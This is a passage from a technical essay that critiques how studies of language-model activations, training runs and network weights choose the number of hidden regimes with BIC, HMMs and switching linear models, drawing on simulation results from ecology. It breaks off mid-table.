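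This comparison can't fail, because the lowest mismatch among 24 pairings is never higher than their average. The p-value has the same problem. The pool contains 20 × 24 = 480 mismatch values, including the 20 minima. Even if the regimes in the refits were unrelated to the original ones, the minima would cluster near the bottom of the pool. If they were exactly its 20 lowest values, their middle would be at about the 2nd percentile, which is where Wang and colleagues found the mean of the minima. Their p-value is therefore about what one would expect from unrelated regimes.

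The metro regimes may well still be reproducible. Across the 20 refits, each active regime's share of all time intervals varied little (for occasional use, it was 16.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points), and the regimes kept the same order by share and by duration. This is better evidence than the matching cost, although splitting a long rectangle would also produce halves of constant size.

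A fair baseline shuffles the data or the assignments, then repeats every later step, including the search for the best pairing. For the metro study, one could shuffle the values of each travel feature among the active user-intervals, then refit and match. This preserves the distribution of each feature but destroys the combinations that define a commuter. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so the stability they found in the trained network is not something SAEs produce from any input. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly on the random network, so a convincing description cannot replace this test.

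The 50 restarts lack such a control. Adding one would take minutes and involve shuffling each of the three features separately across the 1,625 problems, rerunning k-means from 50 starts, and matching the results to a reference fitted to the same shuffled data. If the held-out model's dominant cluster also stayed the same in about 40 of those runs, the original result of 42 runs would mostly reflect how far that model's features lie from the rest.

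## How BIC picked four regimes in the hidden states of eight language models

The 50 restarts on failed reasoning problems all used four clusters, so they can't show whether four is the right number. Researchers usually choose the number of clusters, K, by fitting models with several values of K and keeping the one with the lowest BIC. Carson and Reisizadeh chose their four phases of reasoning this way. They report enough to calculate how much a fourth regime had to improve the fit to be selected, but they don't report the BIC values needed to calculate how much it actually improved the fit.

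### From sentences to four regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh recorded final-layer activations from eight open-weight models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, as the models answered benchmark questions in school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. (The abstract counts seven benchmarks, while the data section lists eight.) They kept one activation per sentence, which gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 transitions between consecutive sentences, an average of only about four per trajectory.

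They analysed the transitions as follows.

1. They discarded every transition in which the activation moved by 10 "normalized units" or less, to remove minor variation.
2. They fitted one linear rule to all the transitions, predicting each activation from the one before. This explained about 51% of the variance (an R² of 0.51).
3. They took the residuals, meaning the part of each move that the rule failed to predict, and projected them onto 40 principal directions.
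4. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the projected residuals and settled on K = 4 because BIC and a related criterion, AIC, suggested it.
5. They fitted an SLDS with four regimes by EM.

A histogram of the residuals' lengths has several peaks, which was the reason to expect regimes. Neither a single normal distribution nor a single Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails) fits the histogram, so two simple kinds of noise are ruled out. But the peaks could also come from pooling eight models whose activations move by different amounts.

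Carson and Reisizadeh don't explain how they did the pooling. Gemma-2B has 2,048 numbers in each activation and Llama-2-70B has 8,192, so one set of principal directions can't serve both without some further step. If each model had its own directions, the first coordinate would mean something different in each. They also leave out the BIC values, the range of K they tried, the form of the covariances, the number of restarts and the share of transitions in each regime. They report that trajectories simulated from the SLDS reproduce the regimes' frequencies, but don't give the frequencies. More fits would have taken little compute, since PCA and SLDS estimation took under two CPU hours in the paper's second experiment.

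Whether the 40 directions hold half of the variance is uncertain. An appendix gives the relative size of what the projection leaves out as 0.50, but the formula for it takes a square root. Squaring 0.50 gives the share of variance lost, which is 25% rather than 50%.

The names of the four regimes have the least support. The paper interprets the regimes as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploratory variance and failure loops, but it doesn't provide sample sentences for each regime or a procedure for assigning the names.

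### What the regimes add to prediction

The researchers' ablation, which removed one part of the model at a time, gives the clearest evidence that something beyond a single linear rule is useful. The last column is the negative log-likelihood on held-out data (lower is better).

| Model | R² | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One linear rule, no projection | 0.51 | 180 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 | 155 |
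| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 | 78 |
| Four regimes, no projection | 0.60 | 210 |
| Four regimes, each with only a constant move | 0.35 | 290 |

In a like-for-like comparison using the same 40 directions, R² rises from 0.58 with one regime to 0.74 with four. Elsewhere, the paper gives the four-regime model a held-out R² of 0.68 and does not explain the difference. The likelihood also improves a great deal, by about 19 nats (natural-log units) per transition if it is reported in nats per trajectory. These results are good evidence against a single linear rule with normal noise, but they don't support four regimes over three or five, because the ablation does not include those models.

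The R² values may also be too high. To predict the next activation, Carson and Reisizadeh average the regimes' predictions, weighted by the probability of each regime. In their formula, these probabilities depend only on activations up to the present. But they write that the probabilities come from forward-backward inference, which their appendix defines as using the whole sequence, including the activation to be predicted. If the probabilities did use later activations, they would contain information about the activation being predicted. This can raise R² substantially even when there are no regimes. For one-dimensional noise drawn from a single bell curve, knowing which half of the curve each value falls in removes 64% of the variance. A one-regime model can't benefit from such a leak, so the comparison with K = 1 would be unfair.

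Transfer between models was weak. An SLDS fitted to Llama-2-70B on the mathematics benchmark GSM-8K had an R² of 0.73 there, 0.65 on the same model's answers to StrategyQA (questions that require several facts), and 0.48 on Mistral-7B's answers to GSM-8K. In all tests between model families, R² ranged from 0.28 to 0.48. Carson and Reisizadeh write that the transferred SLDS often beats a linear model without switching, but they don't show the comparison.

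The 0.73 is hard to interpret because training and evaluation both used all the available trajectories for the chosen model and task. When both used the same model and task, the SLDS was tested on its own training data. The SLDS has nearly 10,000 parameters, but each combination of model and benchmark would supply only about 625 transitions if every model answered every benchmark equally often, so part of the drop from 0.73 to 0.65 is probably overfitting. The four regimes may still be common to all eight models, but the transfer results don't show it. A more direct test would be to fit an SLDS to each model separately, choose K again each time, and compare the partitions.

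### Three regimes for induced beliefs

The second experiment used K = 3. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation on twelve themes into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT, and collected about 3,000 trajectories of about 50 sentences each. At each step they asked the model whether the false claim was true. The belief score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

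Most belief scores were near 0 or near 1. The main text gives this as the reason for using three regimes: factual (below 0.2), transitional, and misinformed (above 0.8). The appendix says the researchers chose K = 3 "via BIC on validation data". Both accounts could be true, but they offer different kinds of evidence. If the scores suggested three regimes and BIC then agreed, that would modestly confirm the choice. If BIC came first, the researchers fitted the interpretation afterwards.

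Using BIC on validation data is also odd. BIC's penalty corrects for overfitting to the training data. Scoring on held-out data already does this, so adding the penalty corrects for it twice and pushes K down.

The three-regime SLDS predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of Llama-2-70B's trajectories and 85% of Gemma-7B-IT's, with R² values of 0.72 and 0.69. The single linear model's R² was about 0.45 according to the text, but 0.35 and 0.33 in the results table. These figures don't show that the regimes match the three bands of belief, because EM used only the activations. A table of regime labels against belief scores would have tested this. The main study has no comparable independent measure for its four regimes.

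Llama-2-70B thus has four regimes in one experiment and three in the other. These counts are compatible because the prompts and projections differ, but the number of regimes therefore isn't a property of the language model alone.

### What BIC charges for a regime

A Gaussian component with a full covariance matrix in 40 dimensions has 40 parameters for its mean, 40 × 41 / 2 = 820 for its covariance and one for its weight, 861 in all. With $p$ extra parameters and $n$ observations, BIC falls only if the log-likelihood rises by more than $\tfrac12 p\ln n$. Per observation, the extra component has to add more than

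$$\frac{p\ln n}{2n}=\frac{861\times\ln 40{,}000}{2\times 40{,}000}\approx 0.114\ \text{nats}.$$

An added component has to raise the density at a typical data point by about 12%, which is a small improvement when spread over 40 dimensions. With diagonal covariances, a component has only 81 parameters, so a gain of 0.011 nats would be enough.

AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter, while BIC's is $\ln n$, which is 10.6 here. AIC therefore favors adding a full-covariance component if it improves the fit by more than 0.022 nats per transition. If both criteria really had their minimum at K = 4, the fourth component added more than 0.114 nats per transition and the fifth added less than 0.022, at least a fivefold drop. A drop that sharp would be the paper's best evidence for four components. But the results would look the same if four was the largest K that Carson and Reisizadeh tried, and nearly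 the same if EM got stuck in poor solutions at K = 5.

Harrasse and colleagues chose K using the mixture, then used the same K for the SLDS. By their parameter count, a fourth SLDS regime in 40 dimensions adds 2,466 parameters, which raises the threshold for adding it to 0.33 nats per transition, almost three times the mixture's. An SLDS regime can also improve the fit more because it has its own linear rule, so BIC could favour either fewer or more than four regimes. The constant-move row of the ablation suggests that this difference between the models matters. The mixture distinguishes regimes only by the average and spread of their residuals, but without separate linear rules the four-regime model predicts worse than a single rule for all transitions.

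### Why more data means more regimes

The price per observation falls quickly as data accumulate. For the 861-parameter component it is:

| Observations | Gain needed per observation (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.89 |
| 40,000 | 0.114 |
| 400,000 | 0.014 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.0016 |

Whether this is a problem depends on the data. If the data come from a mixture of four normal distributions, a fifth component fits only sampling noise. *Model Selection for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2013) uses Keribin's result that the gain in log-likelihood from surplus components then stays bounded as $n$ grows. The penalty keeps growing with $\ln n$, so BIC eventually rejects the surplus components.

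If the clusters are not normal, each extra component can describe a bit more of their true shape. This improves the fit by some fixed amount $\delta$ per observation, or $n\delta$ in total. However small $\delta$ is, $n\delta$ exceeds the penalty $\tfrac12 p\ln n$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, if the data come from a single one-dimensional Laplace distribution, the best single normal distribution falls short of the true density by 0.072 nats per observation, which is the most that any number of extra components could gain on average. With 50 observations, a second component must add 0.117 nats per observation, more than the available gain, so BIC favors a single component. With 10,000 observations, it must add only 0.0014, about a fiftieth of the available gain.

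In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved the corresponding result for Bayesian mixtures. If the mixtures can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily well but their components have even slightly the wrong shape, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as data accumulate. If the analyst sets a maximum number, the posterior typically settles on that maximum. In their simulations, replacing 1% of the data from two normal distributions with Laplace noise was enough to make the inferred number of components grow. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the model found the known number of clusters with 100 cells, but found more clusters as they added cells.

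Their theorem concerns posteriors, not BIC, although BIC approximates the same Bayesian calculation. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) shows that, with a fixed range of K and enough data, BIC selects a K whose best mixture is as close to the true distribution as any in the range. If every added component brings the best mixture closer to the true distribution, BIC selects the largest K in the range. If several values of K tie, there is no general proof that BIC selects the smallest.

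The eight pooled models could produce extra components in the same way. Suppose half the residuals come from one model and half from another whose residuals are 40% larger in every direction, and that both models have normal noise. In 40 dimensions, separating the two raises the log-likelihood by at least 0.42 nats per transition, well above BIC's penalty of 0.114, so BIC would favour two "regimes" that are simply the two language models. Standardising each model's activations separately might remove this difference in scale, but Carson and Reisizadeh do not say what their normalised units are.

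Ecologists have studied over-selection most closely, because they use HMMs to infer what an animal is doing from its movements. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated animals with exactly two states and then violated one assumption of the model at a time. For each violation they generated 100 series of 5,000 steps and fitted two to five states, each from 150 random starts. This is how often BIC was lowest at each number of states:

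| What the fitted model ignores | 2 states (correct) | 3 states | 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of steps | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| A heavy tail in one state | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 14% | 84% | 2% |
| Differences between ten individuals | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Durations that a Markov chain can't produce | 0% | 100% | 0% |
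| Switching that depends on the last two states | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Correlation between steps within a state | 5% | 95% | 0% |

With so many starts, local optima are an unlikely explanation. The extra state describes something real in the data other than a behaviour. Language-model activations could easily violate several of these assumptions at once, although the simulations are one-dimensional and violate them fairly strongly.

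Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2024), in *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, repeated six such tests with three true states and series of two lengths. When individuals differed, or when steps were correlated within a state, BIC did well at finding the right number of states with 5,000 steps (in models that included the time of day), but its success rate halved with 12,000.

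### Reading the whole curve

The minimum of a BIC curve says little without the rest of the curve. Pohle and colleagues fitted HMMs to 25,103 hourly positions of a single muskox in Greenland:

| States | BIC | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350,297 | |
| 3 | 345,456 | 4,841 |
| 4 | 343,665 | 1,791 |
| 5 | 343,147 | 517 |

BIC was still falling at nine states, the most they tried. Adding a third state separated an almost motionless animal from a foraging one, which made biological sense. Adding a fifth split the motionless hours into two states with average movements of 3.4 and 10.8 metres, a difference smaller than the GPS collar's error of about 10 metres. They concluded that three or four states were reasonable, depending on the purpose.

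By the usual rules for BIC, a fall of 517 is overwhelming evidence for a fifth state, but those rules assume that one of the models being compared is about right. The shape of the BIC curve is more useful here. A steep fall followed by a nearly flat stretch suggests that the first few regimes describe the main structure and later ones describe finer details. *High-Dimensional Markov-Switching Ordinary Differential Processes* (2025) chooses two states by eye, at the first such elbow. Judging an elbow is subjective, so readers need to see the plot, with the best value and the spread over several seeds at each K. If the curve is still falling at the largest K tested, it does not identify a K.

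Choosing the number of regimes by held-out likelihood instead of BIC guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't help much when a single component can't fit a regime's shape. If a regime has a heavy tail, the test data will have it too, so a second component that describes the tail will still improve the prediction. Researchers who use held-out likelihood should at least hold out whole trajectories, and whole language models when the data are pooled across models.

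Other criteria favour certain kinds of regime. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) scores the data together with the most probable sequence of states, so it penalises regimes that overlap. In simulations by Pohle and colleagues, it chose two states in every run for three of the seven violations, which involved the time of day, durations and correlated steps. But with three overlapping true states, it chose the right number in only 36% of runs. Dupont and colleagues penalise regimes that are rare or have similar averages. For the movements of eight narwhals, their method chose two states, BIC five and AIC eight, which was the maximum. Two of BIC's five states were hard to interpret and lasted barely longer than one step. When individuals differed strongly, however, the success rate of Dupont and colleagues' method was only 23% to 67% on the longer series.

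Simulation shows how much an extra regime improves the fit when it isn't needed. The analyst fits K regimes, generates many artificial data sets from that fit, and fits both K and K + 1 regimes to each one. The extra regime is credible if it improves the fit to the real data more than it does in nearly all the artificial sets. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) proved that this method works in large samples, and *MSTest* (2024), which presents a software package for such tests, describes a version for multivariate data.

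The test's outcome depends on the noise in the simulated model. If that noise is normal and the real residuals are not, the test will reject one regime even when there is no switching. For the eight language models, a fairer simulation would keep the single linear rule and draw the noise for each sentence at random from the actual residuals. No regime would persist from one sentence to the next, but the residuals would have the same distribution as the real ones, so a Gaussian mixture fitted to them would have practically the same BIC curve, with the same minimum at four. The choice of K = 4 is therefore no evidence that the language models switch between lasting phases. Evidence for that has to come from the order of the sentences, for example if an SLDS predicts real held-out trajectories better than a model that draws the regime independently for each sentence.

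### Where BIC works

BIC is a good choice when the regimes have roughly the shape the model assumes. In Pohle and colleagues' simulations where the model's assumptions held, BIC found the right number of states in every run, while AIC did so in 37%. With three overlapping states, BIC was right in 98% and 100% of runs. Nasri, Rémillard and Thioub (2023), in *Are Information criteria good enough…?*, also found that BIC was the best of seven methods for HMMs with normal noise. On series of 250 steps, it was always right when there was one regime, and right in 95% and 62% of runs in two experiments with two regimes.

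BIC can also choose too few regimes. When Nasri and colleagues simulated counts from two regimes that were hard to tell apart, BIC chose one regime in every run. The same may happen with a 40-dimensional mixture fitted to a few thousand observations, because BIC will only favor another full-covariance component if it raises the log-likelihood by almost one nat per observation.

They also point out that a model with the lowest value of a criterion isn't necessarily correct, and propose testing the fit directly. Their test converts each observation into its percentile under the model's prediction. If the model is right, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Starting with one regime, the analyst adds regimes until the test no longer rejects the model. Like BIC, this procedure will add regimes to compensate for a wrong noise distribution, but plotting the percentiles can show what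 is missing. If only the tails fit badly, a heavier-tailed distribution within each regime may be a better remedy than another regime. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) describes a version in which each cluster is a mixture of several normal distributions.

How much an error in K matters depends on the use. Carson and Reisizadeh wanted, among other things, a model that generates realistic trajectories with little compute. For that purpose, a fifth regime that improves the likelihood is useful whatever it describes. The names they gave the regimes depend more on K. A fit with three regimes would have to merge or redefine some of the four phases, and a fit with five would need another name, even if both predicted the next sentence almost equally well.

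## Hidden Markov models fitted to training runs

Regimes can also describe how a network changes while it learns. Each step of the sequence is then a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, instead of an activation. Researchers can train the same network many times and check whether every run passes through the same regimes. Each run has its own random seed, which is easy to confuse with the HMM's seed.

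### Detour states

Two runs of the same training program can differ by thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) in how long they take to learn a task. To find out why, Hu, Chen and colleagues (*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, 2023) trained 40 networks on each of four tasks, changing only the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. For a fifth task, they used five published training runs of the language model BERT.

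At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as the mean, the variance and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). They standardised each statistic within each run and fitted one HMM to the runs together. They held out 20% of the runs and chose the K with the lowest BIC on those runs. Choosing K this way penalises extra regimes twice, as in Carson and Reisizadeh's second experiment.

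One task was addition modulo 113. Small networks "grok" this task: they memorise the training examples early and only much later learn to solve new ones. The HMM had six regimes. Every run started in regime 1, where it memorised the examples, and reached a low loss in regime 3, but Hu and colleagues found three ways out of regime 1:

| First move | Runs | Mean epoch of convergence | Fall in L2 norm (standard deviations) |
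|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 1,810 | 1.68 |
| 1 to 2 | 34 | 2,950 | 0.59 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 | 5,450 | 2.08 |

They then used linear regression to predict each run's convergence time from the share of checkpoints it spent in each regime. They call a regime a detour state if some runs converge without visiting it and its regression coefficient is positive. In modular addition, regimes 2 and 5 are detour states. The regression explained 98% of the variance in convergence time for modular addition and 96% for sparse parities, where the network must find which 3 of 40 bits matter. On two image-classification tasks, all 40 runs followed a single path, and the regression explained less than 10%.

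The forks appear and disappear when the training setup changes, which is good evidence that they reflect something real. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation (which rescales activations) and used smaller batches, training on modular addition converged about 30 times faster and every run took the same path. When they removed two stabilising features from an image classifier, its single path forked. Runs on one branch converged after 3,530 steps on average, and runs on the other after 7,260. A histogram of convergence times would also have shown this instability. The HMM's additional finding, that slow runs enter a different regime early on, is harder to establish.

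We can tell which regimes go with slow convergence only from the differences between coefficients, not from their signs. A run's shares add up to one, so if the regression has an intercept, we can subtract 1 from every coefficient, add 1 to the intercept and get exactly the same predictions. The coefficients of regimes 2 and 5 would fall from 1.19 and 0.95 to 0.19 and −0.05, and regime 5 would no longer count as a detour. Without an intercept, each coefficient is the predicted convergence time of a run spent entirely in that regime, so most would be positive anyway.

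The high R² is also partly circular. If a regime ends at about the time the network converges, its share of the run is almost the same measurement as the convergence time.

The early forks avoid that problem, but standardising within each run can create them. Suppose the norm drops once, from the same high value to the same low value in every run. If the drop comes after 20% of the checkpoints, the standardised values are 2 before and −0.5 after. If it comes after 80%, they are 0.5 and −2. An HMM could put these two runs in different regimes from the first checkpoint, although their weights have the same norm until the earlier drop. The early regime would then be a result of late convergence rather than a predictor of it. Using one mean and one standard deviation for all runs would prevent this.

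Some detours also depend on very few runs. In sparse parities, 39 of the 40 runs visited the detour state, so it counts as optional only because one run skipped it. If another fit assigned even one of that run's checkpoints to the state, the state would no longer be a detour.

The number of regimes depends on the model and the runs it is fitted to. K-means on the same statistics produced 16 clusters, the maximum allowed, in five of six settings, while the HMM produced between three and six regimes. Modular addition had only three regimes after training was stabilised. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, also found three regimes in a single run, which roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence.

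### The network's seed and the HMM's seed

Comparing forty networks measures how much training varies, but not how much the HMM fit varies, because a network's seed changes the data, while the HMM's seed changes only where EM starts. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick point out in *Optimizing Hidden Markov Language Models* that poor local optima become a bigger problem as the number of states grows.

Hu and colleagues don't report how many starting points they used. A software package for their method uses several. Its guide, visualizing-training's *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, uses the same variable name, `n_seeds`, for the number of networks to train and the number of HMM fits, and sets both to four. According to the package's documentation, Visualization Training's *HMM Module*, the software averages BIC over the HMM seeds at each K but keeps only the best model, so the BIC curve describes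 the average fit while the labels come from the best one. The documented output includes the spread of the scores but no measure of whether the fits agree on the labels.

One could test the detours by refitting the HMM to the same 40 networks from, say, 50 starting points and checking whether the same two modular-addition runs skip a regime that the other 38 visit. This doesn't require matching labels across fits, because the runs are the same in every fit.

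### Putting hidden units in the same order

Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, used an HMM to look for periods in two data sets that change over time. Fakeddit contains Reddit posts sorted into six classes, such as true content, satire and manipulated content. The Yelp data set contains reviews with one to five stars. Guan divided Fakeddit into 35 windows of 60 days and Yelp into 56 windows of 90 days, and trained ten small classifiers with different seeds on each window. The steps of the sequence are therefore separately trained networks, ordered by the date of their data.

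Guan fitted the HMM to the weights themselves, about 2.9 million per network for Fakeddit. This introduces a second permutation symmetry, because a network's hidden units, like regimes, have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the order of the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. This symmetry therefore affects the data before anyone fits an HMM, while the symmetry of the regime labels appears only afterwards.

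Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units that pass on positive values and block negative ones, with incoming weights 5 and 1 and outgoing weights 2 and −3. For a positive input $x$, the output is $2\cdot5x-3\cdot x=7x$. Listing the units in the other order gives incoming weights 1 and 5 and outgoing weights −3 and 2, and the output is still $7x$. But averaging the two lists gives two identical units with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight −0.5, and the output becomes $-3x$. This is the same mistake as averaging over draws whose labels switch, which made Weldon's two groups of crabs look identical.

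Guan aligned the ten networks of each window as follows.

1. Describe each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Average these descriptions over the ten networks to get a reference network.
3. Use Hungarian matching to reorder each network's units so that their total squared distance from the reference is smallest.
4. Recompute the reference and repeat until the order stops changing.

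Before alignment, the networks clustered by seed. After alignment, they clustered by window and traced a fairly smooth path through time. Guan describes matching units only within windows, so unit 17 in one window may not correspond to unit 17 in the next. The smooth path suggests that the unit order is at least roughly consistent across windows, perhaps because networks with the same seed start from the same weights in every window. Matching the reference networks of neighbouring windows as well would remove this doubt.

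Hu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using summary statistics. Reordering the hidden units leaves 12 of their 14 statistics unchanged. The other two use the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which depends on the order of its rows.

### Regimes that can only follow one another

After alignment, Guan used PCA to reduce each network to three numbers and fitted a left-to-right HMM. The sequence has to start in regime 1, and from regime $i$ it can only stay or move to regime $i+1$. All other transition probabilities are fixed at zero:

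$$T=\begin{pmatrix}T_{11}&T_{12}&0&0\\0&T_{22}&T_{23}&0\\0&0&T_{33}&T_{34}\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If every regime can be reached, these zeros rule out all of the K! equivalent labellings except the one in order of time. The starting regime has to be number 1, the only other regime that the sequence can enter from there has to be number 2, and so on. Any other numbering would put a positive probability where the model requires a zero. Unlike sorting by a mean, this method works even when two regimes tie on some coordinate.

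The constraint doesn't determine where the boundaries fall. There are about 131 million ways to cut 35 windows into 11 consecutive blocks, and EM can still stop at a poor one. Regime numbers also may not match between fits. If one fit labels six windows 1 1 2 2 3 3 and another labels them 1 2 3 3 4 4, the last four windows have different labels although both fits group them identically. Comparing boundary positions avoids this problem.

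A left-to-right HMM also can't return to an earlier regime. If restaurant reviews differed between summer and winter, the model would need a new regime for every season, or it would fail to capture the difference. Guan acknowledges this limitation. One check is to compare the fitted means of regimes that aren't neighbours, since two nearly equal means suggest a return.

A left-to-right model assumes that a run never returns to an earlier regime. This would have been wrong for the training runs of Hu and colleagues, because some runs of the destabilised image classifier left their first regime, came back to it and then took the other branch. A strict left-to-right model also forbids skipping a regime, so it couldn't have represented a detour, which is a regime that only some runs visit.

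### How many periods, and how real they are

Guan chose the number of regimes, K, mainly by BIC and checked the choice on left-out seeds. For each K, Guan fitted the HMM to the sequences from nine seeds, computed the likelihood of the tenth seed's sequence, and repeated this until every seed had been left out once. For Fakeddit, Guan tried 2 to 12 regimes. BIC was lowest at 11, and the left-out likelihood levelled off at 10 or 11. For Yelp, Guan tried 2 to 18 regimes. BIC was lowest at 16, while the left-out likelihood was still rising slightly. Both minima are near the top of the range tested, which makes them weaker evidence for the chosen K.

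Leaving out a seed protects against regimes that describe chance differences between training runs. But the tenth network was trained on the same posts as the other nine, so any peculiarity of those posts affects it too. If the ten networks from each window lie close together and far from those of other windows, the likelihood of the left-out networks can keep rising as regimes are added, until every window has its own. A stricter test would train the left-out networks on different posts from the same windows. Guan reduced every window to the size of the smallest, so most windows should have unused posts.

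Neither data set has known true periods, so Guan couldn't directly measure how well the HMM recovered them. Guan tested each classifier on all the other windows to see whether it did better on those in its own regime. The score was the classifier's macro F1 minus the average macro F1 on the test window. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all classes equally. The table gives the difference in score between pairs of windows in the same regime and pairs in different regimes.

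| | Fakeddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes used | 11 | 15 |
| Advantage within HMM regimes | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Advantage within equal-sized blocks | 0.104 | 0.017 |
| Advantage within HMM regimes, comparing pairs equally far apart in time | 0.027 | 0.006 |

Cutting the timeline into equal blocks gives more than 90% of the advantage. Guan reports that the HMM's small lead over equal blocks is significant (p < 0.0001), but the test compares the HMM with regimes whose windows are scattered at random over the timeline. Scattered regimes have almost no advantage, so even the equal blocks, whose lead over themselves is zero, would pass the same test. A fair baseline would use random cuts into consecutive blocks. The comparison with equal blocks somewhat disadvantages the HMM, because its regimes are less even in size and so contain more pairs of distant windows.

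The last row is better evidence. If the data drifted at a constant speed, two windows a given time apart would be equally different whether or not a boundary lay between them, and the advantage would be about zero. The positive values suggest that the data changed faster at some times than at others, but this could happen without distinct periods of stable conditions.

Much of the change is in how common each class is. Fakeddit, for example, has no posts of one class, imposter content, before window 14. The difference in class shares predicted how badly a classifier did in another regime (rank correlation −0.88) better than the distance between the regimes' weights (−0.62). In a regression that also included class shares and time, being in the same regime still added 0.038 to the score on Fakeddit, but the coefficient on Yelp was −0.0003. Guan counts the Yelp result as a small positive effect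 because the permuted data gave even lower values, but it is too small to matter in practice.

### What averaging the seeds conceals

For the final fit, Guan averaged the ten networks of each window into a single point, which reduces noise but leaves very little data. The Fakeddit HMM has 76 free parameters (a mean and a variance in three dimensions for each of 11 regimes, plus ten transition probabilities) and only 105 numbers to fit them to. A regime covers about three windows on average, so each variance is typically estimated from only about three values.

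Guan chose K with the help of the separate sequences and then used it for the averaged sequence, which has a different amount of noise, so the best K may differ. On Yelp, the final sequence never enters the sixteenth regime.

Averaging also hides differences between seeds. If each of the ten networks jumps from one solution to another at a different window, their average moves gradually, and an HMM fitted to the average may insert intermediate regimes that none of the networks was ever in. If five networks stay at one solution and five at the other, the average lies between the two solutions, where none of the networks is.

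Hu and colleagues could find forks because they kept their runs separate. The mean convergence epoch across the 40 modular-addition runs was about 3,140, which is close to the 34 typical runs but doesn't show that two runs were fast and four were slow. A similar analysis of Guan's ten sequences would fit the left-to-right HMM to each seed separately and count how many of the ten fits place a boundary between each pair of neighbouring windows. A boundary that appears in all ten doesn't depend on the network's seed. Repeating each fit from several starting points would show whether the boundary depends on how the HMM was initialized.

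## Counting regimes in base and reasoning-tuned models

Carson and Reisizadeh, like Guan, had to choose how many regimes to use before they could interpret any of them. In July 2026 Harrasse and colleagues treated that number as a result. They compared language models before and after training for long step-by-step reasoning, and reported that the reasoning models "consistently select larger" values of K, the number of regimes. In their view, this training reorganises how a model works through a problem. An extra regime that only fits a heavy tail does little harm in a forecasting model, but here it would be counted as evidence for the finding.

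### The fits

Three of the four comparisons pair a base model (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) with a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The fourth pairs Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The benchmarks are GSM8K (7,473 school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (500 harder problems), SVAMP (800 simple word problems) and MMLU-Pro (4,000 questions on many subjects).

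Harrasse and colleagues took one activation per sentence at a single layer and compressed each into a short vector with CEBRA, an encoder that neuroscientists developed for recordings of brain activity. CEBRA's contrastive training pulls together the vectors of neighbouring sentences and pushes apart those of sentences that are far apart in an answer or come from different problems. The researchers then fitted an SLDS to the vectors with EM and chose K by BIC.

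This table gives the averages over the four benchmarks, with standard deviations across benchmarks and runs.

| Model | Regimes | Persistence | Distance from uniform | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 ± 1.32 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 ± 0.73 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 ± 0.66 | 0.78 ± 0.12 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.10 |
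| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 ± 1.27 | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 ± 0.71 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.17 ± 0.13 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 ± 1.86 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 ± 1.25 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.06 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 ± 1.11 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |

The distance from uniform measures how far each row of the transition matrix is from giving every regime the same probability. The spectral gap is 1 minus the absolute value of the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue, and it is small when the starting regime affects the probabilities of later regimes for a long time.

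The paper calls the first column the effective number of states, but the values look like K itself. Five runs with 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 regimes would give 4.40 ± 0.49, an entry that occurs several times in the results for single benchmarks. Six other entries are whole numbers with no spread. The effective number of states is the exponential of an entropy, which would almost never give values like these.

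### Where the reasoning models have more regimes

The number of regimes roughly doubles in the two smaller Qwen models after reasoning training. In Llama-8B it goes from 4.60 to 4.65, a negligible change given the spread, and the 32B pair differs by a third of a regime. Here are the same counts by benchmark, with the base model first.

| Pair | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SVAMP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
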